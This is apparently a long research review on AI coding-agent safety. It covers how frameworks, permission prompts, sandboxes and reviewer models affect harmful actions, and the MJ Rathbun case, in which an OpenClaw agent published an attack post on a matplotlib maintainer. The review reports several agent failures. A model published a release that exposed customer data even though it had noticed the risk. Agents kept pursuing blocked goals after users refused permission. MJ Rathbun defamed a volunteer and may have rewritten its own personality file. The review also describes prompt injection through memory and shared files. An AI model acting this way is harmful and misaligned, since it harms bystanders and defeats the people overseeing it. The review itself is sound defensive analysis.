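The choice of framework may affect the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *V³AST-Bench* from tests of 11 models in five coding frameworks, covering 51 of the 55 possible pairings. Each of their 212 risky tasks had a harmless version, and they scored a pairing on a risky task only if it completed the harmless version in all four attempts. They counted a task as harmful if any of four runs caused damage that a program could verify.

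| Model | Lowest share of harmful tasks | Highest share of harmful tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (a small model) | 89.4% (OpenCode) | 97.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 56.5% (OpenCode) | 63.6% (Codex) | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) | 14.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) | 48.6 |

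The overall rates only partly support this conclusion, since the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 is no wider than the gap for the small Qwen model. Feng and colleagues base their claim on individual tasks, which more often cause harm in one framework but not another when the model is strong. A weak model that fails on nine tasks out of ten leaves little room for such differences. It is more useful for an operator to know that none of the five frameworks, as configured in these tests, made a weak model safe.

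GLM-5.3 stands out, with a gap of almost 49 points. Feng and colleagues don't explain it, but they did find one way a framework can make a model behave worse. Codex's standing instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no similar instruction. In one test, a user asked Kimi-K3, running in Codex, to publish a release that would let anyone download internal support files. The model recognized that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then noted that the framework's approval setting was "never" and that its instructions were to work autonomously. It concluded that "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option" and published the release. In another run with the same instructions, it decided that working autonomously didn't mean ignoring safety, and stopped.

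This is only one pair of runs, and the wording can't be the only factor, since Kimi-K3's overall rate was just four points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. Still, it shows that a framework's default instructions can lead a model to proceed despite a risk it has already noticed. An approval setting of "never" removes the prompt and may also lead the model to believe that it shouldn't ask.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

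Feng and colleagues turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox so that the agents could work without a person present, and ran everything inside disposable containers. The versions they tested therefore differed from the ones a new user gets, and they warn against reading the results as a measure of either product with strong safeguards on. Their comparison mostly covers the frameworks' instructions, their tools and the way they manage the conversation.

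Yang and colleagues' test had a similar gap. One of their four kinds of attack counted as successful only when code hidden in the project emailed stolen passwords and keys to a mailbox the researchers were watching. The code had to connect to a mail server, so an allowlist that left out that server would have stopped the theft whichever model was running. No such allowlist was in force when the thefts succeeded. The benchmark also favored the attacker, because it included a project only after its attack had worked on at least one of the four agents. Any attack that all four stopped was left out.

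These choices make the experiments a poor guide to what a well-protected framework can do, but OpenClaw's default settings are close to the test conditions, so the results are more relevant to what many people run. For an operator who keeps those settings, the choice of model is probably the most important safety decision left.

### Counting attempts or counting damage

Researchers can measure an agent's safety by whether the model attempts something harmful or by whether the harm happens. An enforced limit acts only after the model has chosen an action. If a model tries to upload a walking club's membership list and a network rule blocks the connection, a test that counts attempts records a failure, but a test that counts actual harm does not. A test that counts attempts therefore can't detect what the network rule contributed.

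Zhi and colleagues measured both. They ran GPT-5.5 in LlamaIndex and added three checks, one at a time. The first matches each tool result to the request that produced it and discards any that don't match before the model receives them. The second attaches a single-use ticket to each result, so that an old result can't authorize a new action. The third rejects actions that rely on outdated information. The table shows the results for the single-use ticket.

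| Kind of work and error | Damage without the check | Wrong action attempted with the check | Damage with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: result from another task | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| File sharing: result from another task | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| File sharing: result no longer valid | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| File sharing: action repeated | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| File sharing: results in the wrong order | 100% | 100% | 0% |

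The model was no better at spotting the error than before and kept requesting the wrong action, but the framework blocked it every time. The check prevented the damage without reducing the number of attempts. None of the three checks blocked a legitimate action in these tests.

To measure what a framework's enforced limits contribute, however, researchers have to leave those limits on as well as count damage. Most of these teams already counted harm that had occurred, at least in a simulated mailbox or bank. But if the framework has no limit between an attempt and its result, counting attempts and counting damage give almost the same number. In Zhi and colleagues' unprotected runs, nearly every wrong action became a wrong result.

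Both the model and the framework clearly affected safety in *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model somewhat more. The paper tests agents on 328 cases in which hostile content stays in an agent's memory, skills or shared files and affects a later task. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the attack is stopped sooner. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the model, the average score ranged from 39.4 in Claude Code to 62.3 in Codex. With Claude Code as the framework, it ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model.

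On this scale, an unsafe attempt with no evidence that it worked scores 20 out of 100, and confirmed damage scores 10 or 0. A framework whose sandbox blocked every attack at the last step would therefore score only 20, close to the score of one that blocked nothing. Zhang and colleagues report attack success separately, and there are good reasons to prefer stopping an attack early. But whether an attack does damage matters a great deal to the owner of the files, and it changes the score by at most 20 points.

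GPT-5.6-Sol may also have scored low in Claude Code partly because the model and the software don't work well together. Feng and colleagues declined to test GPT models in Claude Code because it discards the reasoning those models save between steps.

### Testing what enforced limits could add

If most of these experiments ran without strong limits, they probably understate how much safety a framework can provide. Zhi and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Suppose LlamaIndex had come with the check that matches results to requests, and that it had worked for all eight models and all seven kinds of work as well as it did for GPT-5.5. Every error rate for LlamaIndex would then be zero, while the rates for the other two frameworks stayed the same. Repeating the arithmetic on these altered figures gives:

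| | Model's share | Framework's share |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 74% | 0.7% |
| If LlamaIndex had the check | 26% | 51% |

Adding a single check to one of the three frameworks would make the framework the largest influence on safety instead of a negligible one. The 0.7% was measured on three similar frameworks that all lacked this protection, so it isn't an upper limit on how much a framework can affect safety.

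The altered figures depend on a generous assumption. Zhi and colleagues tested the checks on one model, in one framework and on two kinds of work, and designed them for the failure they were testing. A simpler check, which compared only the order number or file name, stopped mix-ups between tasks, but repeated actions still went wrong every time. Hong and colleagues' airline assistant gives some further support, but it also had a narrow job with rules that someone could write down.

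There is much less evidence on general-purpose assistants. NemoClaw's 45.8% is the only result here that compares OpenClaw with a sandboxed version of itself, and that test barely tested the sandbox's restrictions. A fairer experiment would run both versions on the same cases, let them make real connections to a server the researchers control, and count how much private data arrived. If the sandboxed version leaked just as much, the case for enforced limits would be much weaker.

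Some attacks would probably get past a sandbox in any experiment. In all three frameworks, Bai and colleagues' attacks worked best when the agent was setting up software. In one case, the user asks the agent to configure a search index, and the accompanying instructions call for a plain-text password and sharing across the whole workspace. The agent has permission to write the configuration file, so a sandbox would allow the change. Similarly, an attacker can choose the recipient of a payment the user requested. Code can prevent these harms only if someone has specified which values are acceptable.

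In many of those runs, the model flagged that something was wrong. In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 pointed out a specific risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks on it succeeded. GLM-5.2 did so in 92.2% of runs, and 54.7% of attacks succeeded. Bai and colleagues want frameworks to connect such warnings to controls that block the action. A framework could, for example, hold a change for approval whenever the model has flagged the file it came from. Hostile instructions that the model failed to flag would still get through.

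## Whether permission prompts still protect people who tire of them

Asking a person to approve a risky action helps only if they think about the request. People who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. OpenClaw avoids this problem by not prompting by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a second model handles most approvals by default. How sensible these defaults are depends on how much protection the prompts were providing.

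### Five ways to approve an action

Suppose the walking club's agent wants to email a route map to a member. Frameworks offer several ways to say yes.

| Form of approval | What the operator accepts | What can happen later without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Once | This email | Nothing |
| For the session | Use of the email tool until the session ends | More emails in the same session |
| Always, for a tool or pattern | Every use of the email tool, or every command that starts a certain way | Emails to anyone, with any file attached |
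| Automatic inside a sandbox | A set of folders and websites | Anything within those limits |
| Review by a second model | The reviewer's judgment | Anything the reviewer passes |

People can easily misjudge how much "always" covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and, tired of prompts, clicks "always allow". The permission applies to the search tool, not the folder, so the agent can later search the user's whole home directory without asking. Commands have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The permission prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any text file the user can edit.

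### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic reported early in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, which is little evidence that they would spot a dangerous command.

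Anthropic's experiment is more direct. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a second model to review them.

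| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure to block dangerous commands. They blocked only about 17% of them early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One likely reason for the low early rate is that they were working in a test environment, where a deleted folder wouldn't have mattered to them. People guarding their own files would probably do better, though the experiment can't show how much better. Anthropic also ran the experiment while deciding whether to make auto mode the default.

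Many people stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are as broad as one that allows every Python command.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and assigned causes to each. Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports fit both). The model was a cause in 168 reports and the framework in 218, so few of these accidents were the user's fault alone.

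In the 80 cases, no warning appeared for anyone to ignore. Zhong and colleagues think people turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. That is plausible, but public reports can't show how often prompts work, since someone who stops a bad command has little reason to report it. The 290 also include 83 reports of weaknesses that hadn't caused any known harm.

### What developers say they do

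For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

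The testers' results suggest that the 48% is too high, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. The answers about when people pay attention are more useful. Around 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. If these answers are accurate, people give more attention to requests that look risky and less to those whose prompts hide the risk.

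Deadlines, as well as habit, can keep people from reading permission prompts. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because a framework that learns from a tired person's clicks will learn to approve too much.

### Rules that people write for themselves

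Instead of answering prompts, people could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

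One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
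| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules people wrote themselves gave the least protection, mainly because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan doesn't establish why this group approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with safety.

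Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful either. The model made no dangerous mistakes, since it sent all seven unrequested actions to its group for approval. Participants still approved 46% of them, slightly more than the group with almost twice as many prompts did. This suggests that the number of interruptions isn't the whole problem, but 18 actions in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

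Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but approving one wasn't always a mistake. A traveler might be glad of $12 travel insurance that the agent suggested. Assignment to groups also wasn't fully random, because late in recruitment Yan assigned new participants only to the group that wrote rules. The difference between that group and the one that approved everything remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rule-writing group and the model-reviewed group did not.

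### Leaving the answer to a sandbox or a model

A sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary, because the agent can run commands inside it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not accidents, and an agent can still do damage within its limits. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Limits that are too tight also cause problems. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that didn't fit the work, often because they blocked ordinary jobs such as running tests. Repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox can lead users to turn the sandbox off.

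Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code can judge actions that no fixed boundary covers. Before most commands run, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the model to approve something, and the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The model checks actions quickly, then reasons more carefully about any it flags as doubtful. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

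In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Later versions may be better, since the miss rate on attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the system in response.

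Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Another test shows that how much a reviewer helps depends on the model it reviews. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. A reviewer made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

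According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and version 2.1.283 later made it the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Between constant asking and never asking

Most commercial products offered little between these extremes in May and June 2026, when Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Users could turn Codex's automatic reviewer on or off only for all tools at once.

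The Claude chatbot had a middle setting called "Needs approval", which didn't always make Claude ask before acting. With this setting selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely.

Researchers have proposed many more options. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems. Some turn a user's plain-language rules into limits, some infer from the request what a task should need, and one predicts a user's answers from a few past decisions. Twelve reduce the work for users, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce them predictably, without a model's judgment. None does all three, and only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

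Li and colleagues' system, ConLeash, is a practical example of the middle ground. If an agent wants to email a brochure, the prompt offers choices that limit which files it may attach and who may receive them. ConLeash then allows similar emails without asking and prompts again when the agent tries something broader. In 50 recorded agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 attempts to go beyond what the user had allowed. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they clicked "always allow" in the usual prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. People will evidently use narrower options when they have them, but a study this small provides little evidence of how much harm this prevents.

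### Prompts that show what an action would do

Most approval prompts for commands show the command itself, and even an expert may not be able to tell what it will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files left over from building a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. The prompt would look the same even if that file made the command erase the source code and its entire history, as the file does in an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

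The Caper system runs a command before anyone decides whether to allow it. Caper first copies the agent's container and turns off the network, then records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why.

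On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but it was tested with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its result may not match the product's. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, it occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, whereas reviewers that read only text tended to block harmful and harmless versions alike. OpenClaw's optional auto mode also judges commands mainly by their text, so it probably has the same weakness.

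Caper shows its report to a model, not a person, but the same information could make prompts for people much clearer. If the walking club's agent wanted to run a publishing script, a typical prompt might be:

```
Allow this command?
python3 publish.py --latest
[Yes]  [Yes, and don't ask again for python3]  [No]
```

A more informative one might be:

```
Publish "Saturday's walk" on the club blog?
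The post contains 14 members' phone numbers.
You can delete it later, but people may have copied it.
[Publish]  [Remove the numbers first]  [Don't publish]
```

The second prompt shows whether the action is reversible, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, and does not offer a permanent permission for every Python program.

When an action can be undone, the framework can allow it and ask the user afterward. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak, and it can't recall an email the agent has sent. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.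 The user makes one larger decision instead of many small ones, but still has to read the final summary, and only about half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check an agent's work when it finishes.

### Whether to remove prompts or improve them

One could conclude that permission prompts have failed and should be removed. Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for this view. If people catch one dangerous command in seven and a model catches nearly nine in ten, asking people about every command wastes their time and protects them less than having the model check them.

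The failures may instead come from badly designed prompts. Anthropic's testers saw raw commands and blocked 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Yan's participants had no software background, but they saw plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money. Those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that wording matters. Even with good descriptions, though, these participants still approved about 40% of the unrequested actions.

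Wang and colleagues argue that people will always have to take part because only they know some of what matters. For example, a user's request may not mention that a folder holds the only copy of something. Part of their evidence was that none of the 21 products they studied in April let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. Claude Code's new default has made that evidence out of date, but Anthropic's analysis of auto mode's mistakes supports their argument. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. It might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user could have clarified with one short answer.

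The most promising design therefore lets a sandbox and a reviewing model handle routine actions, and asks a person only when an action is hard to undo and the request leaves real doubt about what they want. The prompt should describe in plain language what the action will do. A good test would show people these prompts only rarely, while they work on their own files. If they still approved most of the dangerous actions, the case for keeping prompts would be much weaker.

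None of this supports removing prompts without replacing them. Anthropic compared human approval with a reviewer that blocked 89% of dangerous commands. OpenClaw's default has no reviewer and blocks none of them, so a tired person who catches 5% still provides slightly more protection.

### Harms that a perfect prompt would miss

A permission prompt can't stop an operator who wants the harm to happen, even if it appears at the right moment and describes the action accurately. It also can't prevent harm to someone else that benefits the operator, as with the gym reservation that an OpenClaw agent canceled.

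The operator may also not know enough to answer a prompt well. If a planted web page gives a false account number for the club's insurer, the prompt can correctly show a £180 payment to that account, and a careful treasurer may still approve it. Prompts, like rules about single tool calls, can also miss harm spread across several actions, such as a large payment split into small ones that each fall below the approval threshold.

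Refusing one action may not stop the agent from pursuing the same result. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging job. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing a single step, such as opening the password file, and ruling out anything that would require the password.

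## Whether the default personality file changes what an agent does

A framework can also influence an agent through the instructions that start every session, before the agent requests any action. OpenClaw puts some of these instructions in its personality file, SOUL.md, along with a few cautions. The cautions are advisory, and they are unusually easy to lose because the operator can rewrite the file and the default text invites the agent to do the same.

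### What the default file contains

At the start of each session, OpenClaw copies SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, into the system prompt. The model remembers nothing from earlier sessions except what the framework gives it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* says that the file "carries real weight" and is the place for tone, opinions, humor and bluntness. Operating rules belong in AGENTS.md.

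OpenClaw's current *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Under its instructions, the agent should help without flattery, have opinions, look things up before asking, and remember that it is a guest in someone's life. A section on boundaries covers private information, half-finished messages and group chats. The end of the file describes files like this one as the agent's memory, which the agent should update, and includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." If the agent changes SOUL.md, it should tell the user.

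The most important caution is "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Under this rule, the walking club's agent can publish the write-up of Saturday's walk because the operator asked for it, but should check before sending it to the local newspaper.

The wording in early 2026 was broader. A copy that one user saved in March, azcomputerguru's *SOUL.md* (2026), has the lines "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Both applied even to a post the operator had requested. A shorter, undated edition of OpenClaw's template keeps both lines, so the developers probably trimmed the text first and changed the cautions later.

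The new rule is clearer in one way, because a model can usually tell whether anyone requested an action, whereas "when in doubt" has no effect if the model has no doubts. But the new rule also has a gap, since an operator who tells an agent to blog every week has, in a sense, requested every post that follows, including one that attacks a club member.

Changing the template also doesn't change the copies already in use. The default personality in Moltis, a separate framework, is nearly the same text that OpenClaw used in early 2026.

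### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent's personality file came from the OpenClaw template but no longer had most of the template's cautions.

The agent used a ten-day-old GitHub account. On 10 February, it proposed a small change to three of matplotlib's files, with measurements showing a 36% speedup, according to a timeline on Longterm Wiki. The maintainers had reserved this task for newcomers to open source. Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the account's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for human contributors.

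The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, about 1,100 words long, that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. Its reply included the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The agent had researched Shambaugh for the post but got some facts wrong. It later published an apology but left the post online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

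The operator came forward anonymously several days later and published the agent's SOUL.md. Shambaugh reprinted it in full in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The table compares it with the default file from early 2026.

| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
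| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions"; "Don't stand down" when right |
| Getting stuck | Try first, then ask | The same |
| Emails and public posts | Be careful, and ask first when in doubt | Nothing |
| Group chats | Be careful, and don't speak for the user | Nothing |
| Private information | Keep it private | Don't leak it |
| General conduct | Treat access to someone's life with respect | "Don't be an asshole"; "Everything else is fair game" |
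| Editing the file | Encouraged, but tell the user | The same |

MJ Rathbun's file contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training. But it lacks the two cautions about public actions, which are the ones most relevant to a blog post.

The case doesn't show that the default file would have prevented the attack. MJ Rathbun's file had a rule against being an "asshole", which plainly covers an attack like this one, and the agent published it anyway. The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on GitHub, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A default line about asking first would have conflicted with that direct order.

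A fair test would give the same model the same rejection many times, half with the default file and half with MJ Rathbun's, and count the attacks in each half. It would also have to include several models, because the operator switched among models from different companies and hasn't said which one wrote the post.

Parts of MJ Rathbun's file are almost the same as lines from a prompt in the OpenClaw developers' personality guide. Operators can paste the prompt into the chat to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. In the prompt, the matching lines call for strong opinions, ban openings such as "Great question", make brevity mandatory and allow swearing "when it lands". The guide was part of OpenClaw by version 2026.5.7, in May, but it isn't clear when the developers first published the prompt, so the operator may not have used it.

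The prompt could easily remove a caution. One of its steps is "Delete every rule that sounds corporate", defined as anything that could appear in an employee handbook. "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" would fit that definition well. The guide includes the warning "Personality is not permission to be sloppy", but not in the text that the operator pastes.

### What is known and what the operator says

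GitHub and the agent's blog publicly record the proposed code, the rejection, the attack and the apology, with the time of each. Shambaugh used the GitHub data to chart the account's activity, as an earlier post on The Shamblog describes. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

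Few people could keep up that pace, so a program was almost certainly running. But the pattern doesn't show whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

Most of the rest comes from the operator, whom nobody has publicly identified. According to the operator, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. The operator told the agent to schedule and manage its own reminders to check GitHub, and supervised it with messages of five to ten words. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator says the only response was "you should act more professional".

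Between the two denials in this account, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The most likely explanation is a missing "not", since the rest of the statement contradicts this sentence.

The evidence for what the personality file said also depends on trusting the operator. The agent's blog carried a matching copy without the last few lines, but the operator could publish there too, so that copy doesn't independently confirm the file.

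Shambaugh weighed the evidence and gave odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It produced long posts faster than a person could, apologized, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and could message the agent throughout |
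| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No attack like this was known before, and many "agents" on Moltbook were people |

These estimates come from one person, the target of the attack, though he had little obvious reason to prefer the explanation that the agent acted alone over the one that its operator was to blame. Willison also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. Under the most likely explanation, this is a case of an agent arriving at harmful conduct by itself. If the operator ordered the attack, no default personality would have made much difference, because the operator also controls the file.

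### Whether the agent rewrote its own file

The 75% covers two possibilities that matter greatly for the design of defaults. The operator may have written a combative file and then let the agent run without intervening, or the agent may have gradually made itself more combative by following the template's suggestion to update the file.

Some lines look human, including the misspelled "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment". Others read as if a model wrote them. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech entered the file. They also say the agent spent time early on reading other agents' posts on Moltbook. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added others. However, an operator has reason to blame the agent for the worst lines.

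MJ Rathbun's file still had the rule about telling the user of any change. If the agent did add those lines, either it broke the rule or the operator ignored the message. The rule is missing from azcomputerguru's March copy, although it was in the default template that Skills421 (2026) reprinted on 12 February in *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw*. Either someone removed the line or that copy came from a version without it.

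A dated history of the file would have settled much of this. skills.sh's *soul-guardian* (2026) describes an add-on that compares SOUL.md with an approved copy, raises an alert when they differ and restores the approved text. The add-on can show what changed but can't prove who changed it. Operators have to find and install it themselves, and its page lists one weekly install.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

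Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) tested personality files more systematically in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A scheduled job started each agent about every 20 minutes to read the site, comment and sometimes post, for roughly 400 sessions per agent.

One agent kept OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it only in their SOUL.md, four in their model and four in the rules in AGENTS.md. The researchers prevented every agent from editing its own SOUL.md, partly because of the MJ Rathbun case. They then measured the length of each agent's posts and comments, how often it asked questions or disagreed, and how many of the site's communities it took part in.

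| What the researchers varied | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment | Communities per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9 words | 261 words | 4 to 9 |
| Model, including the default agent's | 92 words | 216 words | 1 to 8 |
| Rules in AGENTS.md | 66 words | 93 words | 4 to 11 |

The personality file had by far the largest effect on length, but this is what the files instructed. The file for Oracle, the tersest agent, included the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph." The file for Explainer, the wordiest, had instructions to give complete answers, examples and headings. The result shows that a model will follow plain instructions about style for a week on a busy public site, but it is weak evidence on whether a change in character also changes conduct.

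The wake-up messages differed as well. Agents in the personality test were reminded to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while those in the model test were told only to engage with the platform. Some of the personality file's apparent advantage may come from that reminder.

Contrarian, an agent instructed to challenge popular opinions, was the closest in the experiment to MJ Rathbun. It used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent, though that count includes every "but" and "however". Its file also had a rule to "Critique ideas, not agents". A count of insults would have shown whether an agent follows such a rule when the rest of its personality file encourages it to disagree, but Wilson and colleagues measured style, not harm.

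The rules in AGENTS.md came closer to testing caution, and the results were mixed. Two agents had instructions to hold back, think carefully before joining new communities, and stay silent when unsure. One of them, Sentinel, took part in four communities, the fewest of its group. The other, Ghost, took part in eleven, more than any other agent in the study. Ghost was also told to keep no memory between sessions, so it may have been unable to tell which communities were new to it. With only one agent per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

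The default AGENTS.md used in the experiment has its own cautionary list, headed "Ask first", that includes "Sending emails, tweets, public posts". Agents with that file still posted, because their scheduled instructions told them to comment in every session. The researchers wanted the posts, so the agents did nothing wrong, but their behavior shows that a general caution does little to restrict an agent whose operator has given it a standing order to publish.

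### Protecting the file from the agent

If an agent can edit its own instructions, attackers can also use that ability to make a lasting change. A sentence planted in a web page usually affects one session, but if it gets into a personality or memory file, the agent reads it again in every later session.

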